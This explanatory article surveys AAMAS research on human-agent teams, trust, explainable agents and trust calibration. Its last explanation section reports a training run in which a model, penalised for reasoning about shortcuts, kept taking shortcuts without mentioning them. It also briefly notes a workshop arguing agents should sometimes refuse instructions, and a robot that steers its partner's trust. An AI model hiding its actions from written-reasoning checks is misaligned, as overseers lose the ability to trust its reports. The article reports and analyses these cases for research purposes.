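# Human-agent teamwork, trust and explainable agents in AAMAS research

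## How AAMAS studies people and agents working together

Human-agent teamwork is a field of research on how people and autonomous machines share work. An agent here is a program or robot that perceives its surroundings and chooses actions towards goals without step-by-step instructions. Researchers ask what makes a person and an agent a team, how the agent can explain its behaviour, when the person should rely on it, and when it should leave a decision to the person. The answers matter for human oversight of AI, because supervising an autonomous system and working beside one both require a person to judge, with incomplete knowledge, when to step in.

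Much of this work appears at AAMAS, the International Conference on Autonomous Agents and Multiagent Systems. It was formed in 2002 by merging AGENTS (a conference on autonomous agents), ICMAS (a conference on multi-agent systems) and ATAL (a workshop on agent theories, architectures and languages). Its parent body is the non-profit International Foundation for Autonomous Agents and Multiagent Systems (IFAAMAS). More than 950 people from 45 countries took part in the 2026 meeting in Paphos, Cyprus, a record according to the organisers (AAMAS, 2026).

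### The conference and its workshops

Human-agent work is a small part of the AAMAS programme. The 2026 conference had eleven areas, and learning, game theory and planning together drew more than half of the submissions. IFAAMAS's *Welcome Message from the Chairs* (2026) lists 59 submissions for Human-Agent Interaction. The programme committee accepted 14% of these (about eight) as full papers, or 27% including extended abstracts. Both rates were the lowest of any area, but the area is so small that two or three more full papers would have raised its full-paper rate to about 18%, the next lowest, shared by learning and generative AI.

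These rates are comparable only with those of other areas. The eleven areas list 1,541 submissions in total, while the chairs' overall full-paper rate of 25.5% is based on the 1,359 papers that went through review. Comparing 14% with 25.5% would therefore exaggerate the gap.

Relevant work extends beyond the eight full papers a year, because some of it appears under other headings. The topic lists in AAMAS's *Main Track* call for papers put trust, explainability and mixed initiative under Human-Agent Interaction. Teamwork is listed under the area for coordination and norms, explainability also under knowledge representation, and "explainability, trust and ethics for robots" under robotics. Longer papers go to the *Journal of Autonomous Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (JAAMAS), whose authors can also present at the conference. From 2027 AAMAS will publish a second volume, *Findings of AAMAS*,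 for worthwhile papers that are not accepted for the main proceedings. This may bring more of this work into print.

Much of the research also appears in workshops. AAMAS's *Workshops* page for 2026 lists 17, including one on rebellion and disobedience in AI, whose organisers argue that an agent should sometimes refuse an instruction. The workshop closest to the subject is EXTRAAMAS, which has met every year since 2019 to discuss explainable agents and multi-agent systems. In the call for the *8th International Workshop on EXplainable, Trustworthy, and Responsible AI and Multi-Agent Systems*, its organisers say they want to move the field from explanations added after a decision to exchanges with the user that can still affect the decision. The four tracks in 2026 covered the foundations of explainable agents, negotiation and collective decisions, explanation through dialogue, and law and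 ethics.

EXTRAAMAS is small. A bookseller's description of the 2025 proceedings, *Explainable, Trustworthy, and Responsible AI and Multi-Agent Systems*, lists 12 full papers and one short paper from 23 submissions. A University of Bologna catalogue entry for the same volume, edited by Calvaresi, Najaar and colleagues (2025), lists 13 full papers from 24 submissions. The bookseller's figures are probably right, because the Bologna entry's section titles do not fit the volume's contents and seem to come from the 2024 entry.

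### Team, initiative, trust and reliance

Researchers use several everyday words in narrow senses, and an example can show how they differ. Suppose a robot searches a collapsed building while a firefighter outside directs the rescue. The robot can enter spaces too small or dangerous for people. It cannot lift rubble, but the firefighter can send a crew to do that.

A human-agent team consists of at least one person and at least one agent whose tasks depend on each other and serve a common goal. The robot and the firefighter qualify, since neither can get survivors out alone. A camera on a remote-controlled cart would not qualify, however useful, because it makes no decisions. In *Developing Guidelines for Human-LLM Agent Teams*, Yurrita, Dell'Anna and colleagues (2026) count an AI system as a team member only if it is at least partially autonomous and can coordinate joint activity.

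Mixed initiative means that either side may start an action, ask a question or take over a decision. The robot might report a blocked corridor and propose another route, or ask whether to continue with a low battery. The firefighter might take over the steering without being asked. If only the firefighter could start an exchange, the robot would still be autonomous between commands, but the firefighter would learn about the blocked corridor only if they thought to ask.

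Trust and reliance are easy to confuse. Trust is a person's belief that the agent will do its part when the outcome is uncertain, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Reliance is whether the person follows, checks or overrides the agent's advice or actions. A person can have one without the other. A firefighter who thinks highly of a robot may still check its gas reading with a hand-held meter, because checking takes ten seconds and a mistake could kill someone. Another firefighter who doubts the robot may follow it anyway because the roof is about to fall and there is no time to check.

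Some researchers merge the two. *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits* (2025) treats following an opinion as a sign of trust, and changing one's decision as a sign of distrust. This is practical because a computer can record behaviour at every step without stopping to ask questions. But it would class the careful firefighter as distrustful and the hurried one as trusting. A questionnaire would record both attitudes correctly but not what the firefighters did, which determines whether anyone gets hurt. So a result about "trust" can be hard to interpret without knowing how the experimenters measured it. The same is true of results about calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches how reliable the agent is.

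When a team has more than two members, a person's trust in the team can differ from their trust in each member. Prada, Homan and van Kleef (2024), in *Towards Sustainable Human-Agent Teams*, point out that most studies examine whether people trust the agent, and few examine whether they trust the team. The firefighter could fully trust both the robot and the rescue crew and still doubt that the robot's reports will reach the crew in time. Prada and colleagues argue that trust in the team should depend more on how it divides tasks and makes decisions than on the qualities of any one member. Their position paper calls for experiments with larger teams because such experiments are not yet common.

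### Markov decision processes

Many of the agents in this literature choose their actions with the help of a Markov decision process, a mathematical description of a task that unfolds in steps. It has four main parts:

- a set of states, which are the situations the agent could be in (the robot is at the foot of the stairs, its battery is half full)
- a set of actions
- for each state *s* and action *a*, the probability *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) that the next state will be *s′*
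- a reward *R*(*s*, *a*), a number for how good or bad it is to take that action in that state.

A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward, usually weighting later rewards somewhat less than earlier ones. "Markov" refers to the simplifying assumption that the probabilities for the next step depend only on the current state and action.

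The basic model assumes that the agent always knows which state it is in. A search robot does not, since it cannot see whether a staircase will hold. The partially observable version, which researchers abbreviate to POMDP, drops the assumption. The agent receives observations that are only probably correct, and it keeps a probability for each possible state. The technical name for this set of probabilities is a "belief". After taking action *a* and receiving observation *o*, the agent updates its belief *b* by Bayes' rule:

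*b′*(*s′*) ∝ *P*(*o* | *s′*, *a*) × Σ *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) *b*(*s*), where the sum runs over all states *s*.

In a made-up example, the stairs are equally likely to be sound or unsound, and the robot's sensor is right 80% of the time. The probability that the stairs are sound rises to 0.80 after one "sound" reading and to about 0.94 after a second, independent one. Crossing sound stairs earns 10 points, falling through unsound ones loses 100, and taking a detour scores 0. After one reading, crossing has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12, so the robot should take the detour. After two readings, the expected value is about +3.5, so it should cross.

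The firefighter sees the robot declare the stairs sound and then stop to scan them again, but doesn't see the calculations behind this. In *The Dynamics of Human-Agent Trust with POMDP-Generated Explanations*, a paper from outside AAMAS, Wang, Pynadath and colleagues (2017) write that a POMDP's behaviour may be optimal and yet "often impenetrable to human teammates". People then trust the system too much or too little, and misuse it or stop using it. A POMDP also contains useful material for an explanation, because the probabilities and rewards behind each choice are explicit numbers.

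The unknown part of the state can also be something about the person. In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018), a robot clears a table while a person watches and may intervene. The robot cannot observe the person's trust, so it keeps a running estimate on a seven-point scale. It moves plastic bottles first and picks up a wine glass only after the estimate has risen. A version that ignores trust starts with the glass, and a person with low initial trust steps in to stop it. The trust-aware robot avoids the interruption, but success with plastic bottles is weak evidence that it can handle glass. A robot that plans this way influences its partner's trust as well as estimating it, and the partner's readiness to intervene may be the only safeguard.

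### Which properties of human teams carry over

The definition of a team above comes largely from research on people. In *Toward a Quality Model for Hybrid Intelligence Teams*, Dell'Anna, Murukannaiah and colleagues (2024) asked hybrid intelligence researchers how much of that research applies when some team members are machines. Hybrid intelligence is the idea that AI should add to human intelligence instead of replacing it. The study started from the Team Diagnostic Survey, an established questionnaire that assesses the strengths and weaknesses of human teams across 22 properties.

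Fifty researchers attended an introduction and about two and a half hours of small-group discussion. They considered four example teams: people and robots in a warehouse, a viewer and a film recommender such as Netflix, a researcher and an AI research assistant, and a shepherd with dogs. The organisers then asked each participant to fill in one third of the survey alone. Only 15 did, five for each third, so every percentage about a property is based on five people (60% is three people).

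All 22 properties reached at least that 60%. Eight of them won the support of all five respondents and also gave nobody trouble when applied to AI:

- clear membership
- interdependence
- a clear purpose
- a purpose of some consequence
- diversity among members
- room for members to use judgment and take initiative
- the right team size
- norms for acceptable behaviour.

Coaching and rewards did worse, but three of five respondents still called them important, so the study leaves their relevance uncertain. Both were hard to define. Some respondents could think of nothing in current systems that resembled coaching except help desks, tutorials and lists of frequently asked questions, all of which leave the person to do the learning. It was also unclear what rewarding an AI member would involve. "Effort" was similarly hard to define, because machines have no motivation of their own for the team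 to succeed.

Dell'Anna and colleagues trace many of these problems to an asymmetry between people and machines, which is clearest in interdependence. Respondents agreed that interdependence matters but rated it low in the three human-AI examples: 2.8 out of 5 for the warehouse, 2.6 for the viewer and recommender, and 2.0 for the researcher and assistant. They gave the shepherd and dogs 4.4. They explained that the AI could do nothing without the people, who could do their jobs without it. The definition of a team requires mutual dependence, so these ratings make it doubtful that the three examples are teams.

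The asymmetry has practical consequences. Respondents asked whether a software update counts as a change of team member, given that it can alter how the team interacts. After an update, the firefighter's months of experience with the robot's errors may be of little use. Respondents also asked whether a team has a property, such as learning from its mistakes, if only the human members have it. Dell'Anna and colleagues recommend separate criteria for different kinds of member, so that coaching and recognition might apply only to the people. Drawing on earlier studies, Prada and colleagues report that people tend to expect agents to perform their assigned task perfectly but do not expect them to contribute to teamwork. An agent that interrupts to check whether the plan has changed may therefore get no credit, even if the team needs it to check.

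The resulting "quality model" has seven main attributes: boundedness, interdependence, competency, purposefulness, initiative, normativity (shared norms) and effectiveness. The model is best read as a checklist from informed people. The study did not measure how any team performed, so it cannot show that teams with more of these attributes do better work. One of its premises is also out of date. Respondents in 2023 could say that the AI did no work on its own, but Yurrita and colleagues, four of whom also worked on the earlier study, describe language-model agents that plan and carry out whole workflows with external tools. Their paper, which offers 24 guidelines for teams with such agents, won the best paper award at AAMAS 2026.

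### The main research groups

Both papers come mainly from two Dutch universities. Davide Dell'Anna and Pınar Yolum at Utrecht University, and Pradeep Murukannaiah and Catholijn Jonker at Delft University of Technology, have worked out what a human-AI team needs and how to design one.

At the University of Southern California's Institute for Creative Technologies, Ning Wang and David Pynadath generate explanations automatically from a robot's POMDP and test how these affect people. They presented this work at AAMAS 2016 with Susan Hill of the US Army Research Laboratory, in *The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams*. *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team*, a companion paper at that year's Human-Robot Interaction conference, compares different explanations.

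In Israel, Sarit Kraus's group at Bar-Ilan University is known for agents that negotiate with people and advise them, and Ofra Amir's group at the Technion studies how to help people understand an agent's overall behaviour. In *HIGHLIGHTS*, Amir and Amir (2018) found that people were better at judging agents' capabilities after seeing summaries from the paper's algorithm than after seeing baseline summaries. Ofra Amir, Finale Doshi-Velez of Harvard and David Sarne of Bar-Ilan later set out a general framework for such summaries in *Summarizing agent strategies*, published in JAAMAS.

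The EXTRAAMAS organisers are Davide Calvaresi (HES-SO, Switzerland), Amro Najjar (Luxembourg Institute of Science and Technology), Kary Främling (Umeå and Aalto universities) and Andrea Omicini (University of Bologna). Their main contribution as a group is the workshop, which gives research on explainable agents a regular meeting and a volume of proceedings.

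## How agents explain their behaviour

People want explanations from an agent for different purposes. Suppose the search robot turns away from a staircase. The firefighter may want to know why it turned away that time. Before using the robot in another building, they may want to know how it generally behaves near stairs. During a rescue, when a crew is about to climb the staircase, they may only need to hear that it is unsafe.

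The success of an explanation depends on its purpose. An explanation of a single action succeeds if the person can then tell what would have changed the action, for example to find a programming error. An explanation of an agent's general behaviour should let the person predict what the agent will do in a new situation, or choose the better of two agents. A message during an emergency has to lead the person to the right action in time.

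Many studies ask participants whether they found an explanation helpful. These ratings have some value, since people tend to ignore explanations they dislike. But someone who reads a short, fluent explanation cannot see what it leaves out, and may be just as satisfied with a false one.

### Reasons for a single action

The oldest approach in this literature uses belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents. A BDI program stores its information about the world as "beliefs", the outcomes it should bring about as "desires" or goals, and the plans it has committed to as "intentions". The programmer writes a library of plans, each with a goal, a condition and a list of steps. When the agent receives a goal, it carries out the first plan for that goal whose condition matches its beliefs. If that plan fails, it tries the next matching one.

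Winikoff (2017), in *Debugging Agent Programs with “Why?” Questions*, defines what a correct answer to "why did you do that?" would be for such a program. An explanation is an earlier point where the program could have gone another way, and where going another way would have prevented the action. Suppose the robot has two plans for reaching the upper floor, in this order:

1. If the stairs are sound, drive to the stairs and climb them.
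2. If the ramp is clear, drive to the ramp and climb it.

The robot climbs the ramp, and the firefighter asks why. Winikoff's definition collects everything that had to be true for this to happen:

- The robot had the goal of reaching the upper floor.
- It believed that the ramp was clear.
- It did not believe that the stairs were sound, so the stairs plan did not apply.
- The step before, driving to the ramp, had succeeded.

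The firefighter can then ask about any item. Asking why the robot didn't believe the stairs were sound leads back to a sensor reading. Asking about the goal leads to the task the firefighter set, where the explanation ends. If the robot had tried the stairs first and failed, the third item would report that failure. The program gives the nearest causes first, because a complete answer would go back to the start of the mission.

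Winikoff demonstrates the definitions on an example scenario. The evidence that asking "why" questions helps comes from the Whyline, an earlier tool by Ko and Myers for debugging ordinary programs. According to Winikoff, it cut debugging time by a factor of eight in one study, and in another, novices using it were about twice as fast as more experienced programmers working without it. *The "Why did you do that?" Button* (Koeman, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) applies work on debugging agents to robots whose users are not programmers.

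Those users probably want less than the full list. In *Guidelines for Developing Explainable Cognitive Models*, Harbers, Broekens and colleagues asked eight navy instructors to explain the actions of virtual characters in a training simulation of a fire on a ship. Of the 88 explanations, 62 contained one belief or goal and the other 26 contained two.

Whether an agent should explain an action with a belief or a goal seems to depend on the listener. In a second study, 20 people who did not know the task chose between explanations of a leading firefighter's actions. When the firefighter had picked one of several alternatives, as the robot did with the ramp, these novices chose the belief directly behind the action 85% of the time. "The ramp was clear" would suit them better than "I had to reach the upper floor". The instructors favoured goals more than the novices did. When an action was one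 of several needed to achieve a goal, the instructors chose beliefs 17% of the time and the novices 50%.

Harbers and colleagues suggest that novices learn more from an explanation that gives a belief, because goals are easier to guess, and that experts may not realise this. But the two groups saw different scenarios, which could also explain the difference. The studies measured which explanations people preferred but did not test whether trainees learned more from them.

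### A picture of general behaviour

Even a perfect answer about the ramp gives the firefighter little idea of what the robot will do in the next building. The firefighter could watch recordings of the robot, but most of what it does is uneventful. HIGHLIGHTS, an algorithm by Amir and Amir, picks out short clips of the moments when the agent's choice matters most.

It finds them with the agent's own action values. The value *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the total future reward the agent expects if it takes action *a* in state *s* and follows its usual policy afterwards. The importance of a state is the gap between its best and worst actions:

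*I*(*s*) = max *Q*(*s*, *a*) − min *Q*(*s*, *a*), taken over all actions *a*.

The agents in the study played a version of Pac-Man. In an invented example, Pac-Man is in an empty corridor where going left is worth an expected 410 points and going right 400, so the state's importance is 10. Later there is a ghost on the left and a power pellet on the right that would let Pac-Man eat ghosts for a while. Going left is now worth 40 points and going right 620, so the importance is 580. A viewer can learn much more about the player's skill from the second situation.

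With the settings used in the study, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Run 50 simulated games and compute the importance of each state as it comes up.
2. Select the state if the summary has fewer than five clips, or if the state scores higher than the lowest-scoring clip, which it then replaces.
3. Save 40 consecutive states around it, including ten that come afterwards, so that viewers see how the situation arose and how it ended.
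4. Skip the next 50 states so that clips do not overlap.

The five clips can be very similar, so a variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares each new state with the most similar one already in the summary and replaces that one if the new state is more important.

Amir and Amir tested whether the clips help people pick the better of two agents. Their three agents had trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 episodes and scored 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points on average. Forty participants watched summaries of two agents at a time and chose one to play on their behalf, earning ten cents for each correct choice. The odds of a correct choice were about 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with the first clips of a recording, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. The advantage over random clips was statistically significant only for the 400- and 2,000-episode agents.

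A second experiment with 48 people gave stronger results. The odds of a correct choice were 3.1 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with random clips, and 5.2 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV beat HIGHLIGHTS only when people chose between the two weaker agents, which was the hardest pair.

The experiments also show why people's own impressions are a poor test. In the second experiment, participants chose better with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips but were no more confident. Amir and Amir suggest that viewers of a short summary don't know what it leaves out.

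Amir and Amir acknowledge two weaknesses in the importance score. It depends on the worst available action, even one the agent would never consider. If Pac-Man could also quit at any time for 0 points, the corridor would score 410 and the ghost encounter 620, and the contrast between them would mostly disappear. The score also relies on the agent's own judgment. A badly trained agent may not recognise a dangerous situation, so the summary could leave out the moments that a supervisor most needs to see.

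Later research found another problem with using HIGHLIGHTS to compare agents. It summarises each agent separately, so the clips may show two agents in different situations. Amir and Amir had already suggested showing states in which the agents would act differently.

### What a person needs to know now

An operator in an emergency has no time to watch clips or ask follow-up questions. In *Planning Ahead with RSA*, Das, Duff and colleagues (2026) designed an agent that decides which problems to mention, when, and in how much detail. The paper won the best student paper award (AIhub, *Congratulations to the #AAMAS2026 best paper award winners*, 2026). The agent's messages describe the situation rather than its own reasons, but any explanation given during a task also competes for attention.

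RSA stands for Rational Speech Act, a framework from linguistics in which a speaker chooses words by simulating how the listener will interpret them. The listener combines the message *u* with prior expectations about each thing *p* it could refer to:

*L*(*p* | *u*) ∝ *S*(*u* | *p*) × *P*(*p*)

Here *S*(*u* | *p*) is the probability that a literal speaker would use *u* for *p*, and *P*(*p*) is how strongly the listener already expects *p*. In the paper's test environment, an operator monitors six readings on each of four drones, so "battery" could refer to any of four readings. To an operator with no prior expectations, each of the four has a probability of 0.25. An operator who was warned about drone 3 might start with 0.35 for its battery and 0.05 for each of the other three batteries. For this operator, the probability that "battery" refers to drone 3 is 0.35 / 0.50 = 0.7, so the short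 message may be enough.

The agent then predicts how the message will change what the operator believes. The more attention a reading gets, the closer the operator's belief moves to its true value:

new belief = attention × 1 + (1 − attention) × old belief

Each belief is the probability the operator gives to the true value. If attention equals the probabilities just calculated, the warned operator, starting at 0.5, moves to 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85. An unwarned operator who starts at 0.1 reaches only about 0.33 and would need to hear "drone 3 battery".

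The longer message takes three time steps, the short one takes two and a beep takes one, and the agent can say nothing else in the meantime. So it searches possible sequences of messages over seven steps and picks the one with the highest total reward. The reward at each step is the sum of the operator's beliefs in the true values of all readings that are critical at that step. In one of the paper's scenarios, four problems arise in quick succession. A simpler version of the agent names two in full and ends with a beep, for a reward of 13.74. The full version says "battery", "drone 2 rotor" and "altitude", leaving out the drone where the operator can probably infer it, and gets 19.08.

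Over 800 simulated trials, the full agent did better than versions that lacked planning, a model of the individual user, or both. But the simulated users interpreted messages just as the agent's model assumed, and the agent knew what each user was aware of and what would happen next.

A follow-up study, *Must AI Spell It Out?* (Das, Demberg and Feit, 2026), tested the planning agent with 114 participants. They watched the drones with the help of either this agent or a conventional one, which announced each problem in full until it ran out of speaking time and then only beeped. Participants caught 85.8% of problems with the planning agent and 78.5% with the conventional one. After an incomplete message, their first click was correct 92.7% of the time, compared with 29.0% for someone going by the words alone.

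In the simulations, modelling the user helped most when the user already knew about many of the problems, but with real participants the gain was larger when the briefing had covered few of them. It was 11.5 percentage points in those scenes, and a statistically insignificant 3.3 points in scenes where the briefing had covered most problems. One reason may be that the conventional agent used up its time on early problems. It announced none of the 332 problems that arose late in a scene, while the planning agent announced 83% of 333 such problems. The gain may therefore come largely from better choices about what to mention, and Das and colleagues say that their design cannot isolate the effect of shorter messages.

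Participants rated the planning agent helpful in 92.9% of scenes and the other agent helpful in 83.8%. The higher ratings went with faster and better reactions, but not with a better understanding of what had happened, judging by participants' answers when asked afterwards which readings had been critical, which were no more accurate overall. That could be a problem for a supervisor who has to brief a colleague at the end of a shift. The experimenters also knew from the briefings what each participant had been told, but an agent in real use would have to guess this.

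### How much explanations help

Experiments like these were not the norm in earlier research. *Explainable Agents and Robots* (Anjomshoae, Najjar and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 62 papers on agents and robots that explain their behaviour, selected from 303. Many were purely conceptual, had no evaluation or used fairly simple scenarios. The most common motives for providing explanations were transparency (28 papers) and trust (22). Only four papers aimed at education and three at debugging, two goals for which it is easier to check whether an explanation worked.

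A recent experiment measured performance directly and found no clear benefit from explanations. In *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration*, Fernandes and Sardinha (2026) had people play Overcooked-AI, a cooking game, with a two-level learning agent. The upper level chooses one of twelve subtasks, such as putting an onion in a pot, and the lower level carries it out. The agent explains itself by stating its current subtask ("I want to put onion in pot"). Constant explanations overwhelmed players in pilot tests, so the agent gave them only at certain moments, such as when the person was in its way.

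Of the 38 participants, 14 received no explanations, 14 read them and 10 heard them. Players without explanations averaged 125.0 points and those who received them averaged 114.2, a difference that was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.136).

The reported averages and spreads give a 95% confidence interval from about 25 points worse with explanations to about 4 points better. This counts against a large immediate benefit for players like these, who were mostly experienced gamers, but is compatible with a small benefit, no effect or considerable harm. With groups this small, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of around 20 points. Detecting a medium-sized effect as reliably would need about 64 people in each of two groups.

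Players who heard explanations improved fastest, by 11.2 points per session compared with 5.4 for those who got none, but this difference could also be due to chance. Several players in the text group said they did not notice the explanations until later sessions, so part of the experiment tested the display more than the explanations.

### Whether an explanation gives the real cause

An explanation can please people, and even help them, without giving the actual cause of an action. One test is to change the stated reason and see whether the action changes. The robot's answer about the ramp passes this test because the robot would have taken the stairs if it had believed they were sound. The answer is guaranteed to pass because the program reads it from the same beliefs, goals and plans that produced the action. Explanations generated from a robot's probabilistic model of its task have the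 same advantage. Harbers and colleagues contrast their approach with Debrief, an older system that inferred a virtual character's beliefs without access to them.

This guarantee covers only what the program records. If a neural network judged the stairs unsafe from a camera image, the record may contain that judgement but not what in the image led to it, in which case the firefighter cannot find out by asking. An accurate explanation can also go out of date. The cooking agent sometimes switched subtasks halfway through, so its actions no longer matched the intention players had heard.

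When agents have no explicit goals, researchers can try to infer goals from their behaviour. *Explaining Agent Intentions* (Montese, 2026) describes a method that builds a statistical map of how often a self-driving car moves from one situation to another. The car's "intention" to avoid a collision is then the probability that it will go on to do so from its current situation. If a car brakes when another vehicle cuts in, the method might explain that it stopped because this probability was high. But the probability depends on both what the car is trying to do and what its surroundings make likely, so a car that often stops because of heavy traffic could appear to have a strong intention to stop. Montese is working on separating the two.

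Montese also asks whether reliable explanations are always possible for agents that contain language models. These models can write out their reasoning before they act, and the text looks like the record of a BDI agent, but nothing in their design ensures that it gives the real cause of the action. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone judging the model by its reasoning alone would have overestimated how much its behaviour had improved.

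## Matching trust to an agent's reliability

A good explanation can help a person decide when to rely on an agent and when to overrule it. The aim is calibrated trust, which matches the agent's reliability. In *Trust repair in human-agent teams*, Kox, Kerstholt and colleagues (2021) distinguish "overtrust", when a person trusts the agent more than its abilities justify, from "undertrust", when they trust it less. According to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), the agent's trustworthiness must also cause the trust. A firefighter who trusts a reliable robot because of its pleasant voice would not meet this condition, and would trust an unreliable robot with the same voice just as much.

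### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Even a reliable agent is sometimes wrong, so it matters which of its judgements a person accepts. Suppose the search robot classifies 100 rooms as safe or unsafe and gets 80 right. Two firefighters, Ana and Ben, each accept 80 of its judgements and reject 20 (the counts are invented):

| | Robot right (80 rooms) | Robot wrong (20 rooms) |
|---|---|---|
| Ana accepts | 76 | 4 |
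| Ana rejects | 4 | 16 |
| Ben accepts | 64 | 16 |
| Ben rejects | 16 | 4 |

Over-reliance is the share of wrong judgements that a person accepts, which is 4/20 = 20% for Ana and 16/20 = 80% for Ben. Under-reliance is the share of right judgements that a person rejects, which is 4/80 = 5% for Ana and 16/80 = 20% for Ben. Since a room is either safe or unsafe, rejecting a wrong judgement gives the right answer. Ana therefore makes 92 correct decisions. Ben makes 68, fewer than the 80 he would have made by accepting every judgement.

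Ben accepts the robot's judgements exactly as often as the robot is right, but that total doesn't show whether he accepts the correct ones. A researcher who looked only at the total might wrongly conclude that he relies on the robot well. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* points out that researchers often measure both calibration and reliance by counting how often people follow an AI's advice. Much other work uses a single overall trust rating, according to *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026). Such a rating also cannot show whether people trust the system at the right moments.

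Some studies measure under-reliance and over-reliance separately. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), which studies people and computers answering questions together, reports a rate of 3.9% for missed opportunities to use the AI and 1.7% for cases where the AI misled people. It also cites a review that found under-reliance to be the more common error across human-AI systems.

### A robot that states its confidence

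At AAMAS 2016, Wang and colleagues presented an experiment on whether explanations improve these decisions. Each participant carried out three missions with a simulated robot and searched eight buildings per mission. The robot scanned a building and declared it safe or dangerous, and the participant decided whether to wear protective gear. Putting the gear on or taking it off took about 30 seconds. Meeting a danger without it was fatal, and the team had to search the whole town again.

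The robot chose its recommendations with a POMDP, and a program turned the numbers in this model into sentences by filling in templates. If the robot gave a probability of 0.67 that the doctor's office was safe, the program could report:

- the decision (the office is safe)
- the robot's confidence ("I am 67% confident about this assessment")
- the likely outcome (a 33% chance of injury without protective gear)
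- what each sensor had detected
- how reliable a sensor is (the camera software misses gunmen 30% of the time, for example)
- the effect on the robot's goals (the gear will slow the participant down a little).

To get the chance of injury, the program multiplies the probability of each possible state by the chance of injury in that state and adds the results. If injury is certain in a dangerous office and impossible in a safe one, this gives 0.33 × 1 + 0.67 × 0 = 0.33.

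The experiment compared two robots and four kinds of message, with a separate group of participants for each of the eight combinations. One robot was always right. The other had a faulty camera that missed gunmen, so it sometimes declared a dangerous building safe. Its messages gave either the decision alone, or the decision with readings from two sensors (chemical sensor and camera), readings from three (the same two and a microphone), or a confidence level. Wang and colleagues recruited 220 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and analysed data from 202. The averages for the faulty robot were:

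| | No explanation | Two sensors | Three sensors | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missions completed | 52.2% | 43.0% | 93.7% | 97.0% |
| Correct decisions | 71.9% | 74.0% | 87.0% | 91.9% |
| Recommendations followed | 74.2% | 77.0% | 81.5% | 84.6% |
| Trust in the robot's ability (1–7) | 4.31 | 4.28 | 6.07 | 6.15 |
| Felt understanding (1–7) | 3.66 | 4.46 | 5.71 | 5.51 |

Readings from two sensors did not help. Participants could learn from them that the camera was unreliable, but when it reported no gunmen, they still could not tell whether the building was safe, so their only safe option was to wear the gear every time. The microphone helped because it could pick up a suspicious conversation that contradicted the camera. With the confidence level, participants did not have to compare the sensors themselves. When the sensors disagreed, the robot's probability fell, so its wrong assessments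 tended to come with lower confidence.

People made significantly more correct decisions when the robot stated its confidence (up 20 percentage points), but they did not follow significantly more of its recommendations (up 10.4 points). A decision was correct if the person followed right advice or rejected wrong advice. If the robot was right equally often in both groups, following right advice rose by (20 + 10.4)/2 = 15.2 points and following wrong advice fell by (20 − 10.4)/2 = 4.8 points, so most of the improvement came from people rejecting good advice less often.

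When the robot made no errors, explanations did not significantly affect participants' trust, their sense of understanding, their correct decisions or mission success. Participants had no errors to diagnose, and Wang and colleagues suggest they may never have looked closely at the explanations.

### Better decisions and calibrated trust

The experiment is better evidence that explanations improve decisions than that they help people match trust to reliability. Trust in the faulty robot reached 6.15 when it stated its confidence, close to the average of 6.46 for the perfect robot. The published averages imply that people rated the perfect robot about two points higher without explanations, and that the gap almost disappeared when the robots stated their confidence. Judging by the questionnaire alone, explanations made trust match reliability less well. The higher rating may still be reasonable,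 since a robot with a faulty camera is more useful if it signals its doubts.

The size of the improvement is also uncertain, because the participants who got no explanation and those who got stated confidence were recruited at different times. Wang and colleagues added the two helpful explanations only after a first round of 120 participants had shown no benefit from the two-sensor version. For the second round, they recruited another 100 people and removed the advice about protective gear from the messages. With the perfect robot, where explanations had no significant effect, mission success works out at roughly 76% in the first-round groups and 93% in the second-round groups. This gap suggests that part of the 45-point gain with the faulty robot could reflect differences between the rounds.

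All 18 people excluded for incomplete data were in groups that received explanations, and they made up about 11% of those groups. If careless participants were more likely to drop out, their absence would make the explanations look better than they were.

A later experiment avoids these problems because the same people worked with and without explanations. *Is It My looks?* (Wang, Pynadath and colleagues, 2018), a Persuasive Technology conference paper, reports on 61 students at a US military school who completed eight missions of 15 buildings each. The robot was right about 12 buildings in every mission. When it stated its confidence, correct decisions rose from 69% to 85.1%, and trust rose from 2.99 to 5.07 out of 7. However, the share of recommendations that participants followed fell from 89.3% to 78.9%, so a study that measured trust by how often people followed the robot would have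 wrongly concluded that trust fell.

Wang and colleagues take 78.9% as a sign of better calibration because it is close to the robot's 80% accuracy. Ben's example shows why that match is weak evidence, but the rise in correct decisions is stronger evidence. If "correct" means that the choice suited the building, as in 2016, participants without explanations followed nearly all of the robot's wrong assessments, while those told the robot's confidence followed about a third.

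The 2018 study also tested participants' understanding of the robot, whereas the 2016 study had only asked them whether they understood it. Participants felt they understood the robot better when it stated its confidence (3.65 out of 7, up from 2.75). But they correctly named the faulty parts in only 27.5% of cases, down from 41.4% without explanations. Wang and colleagues suggest that people who received a confidence level relied on it, while the others had to work out for themselves what was wrong. Stated confidence may therefore be more useful to someone who has to act on a recommendation than to someone who has to repair the robot.

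Confidence levels can also mislead. Suppose that half of all buildings contain gunmen, and that the robot assumes its camera misses them 30% of the time and never gives a false alarm. If the camera shows nothing, the robot computes a probability of 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3), or about 77%, that there are no gunmen. If the camera is broken and misses everyone, the correct figure is 50%. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) notes that AI agents' confidence estimates are still often poorly calibrated. It recommends testing whether users do better with reliability estimates based on an agent's past performance.

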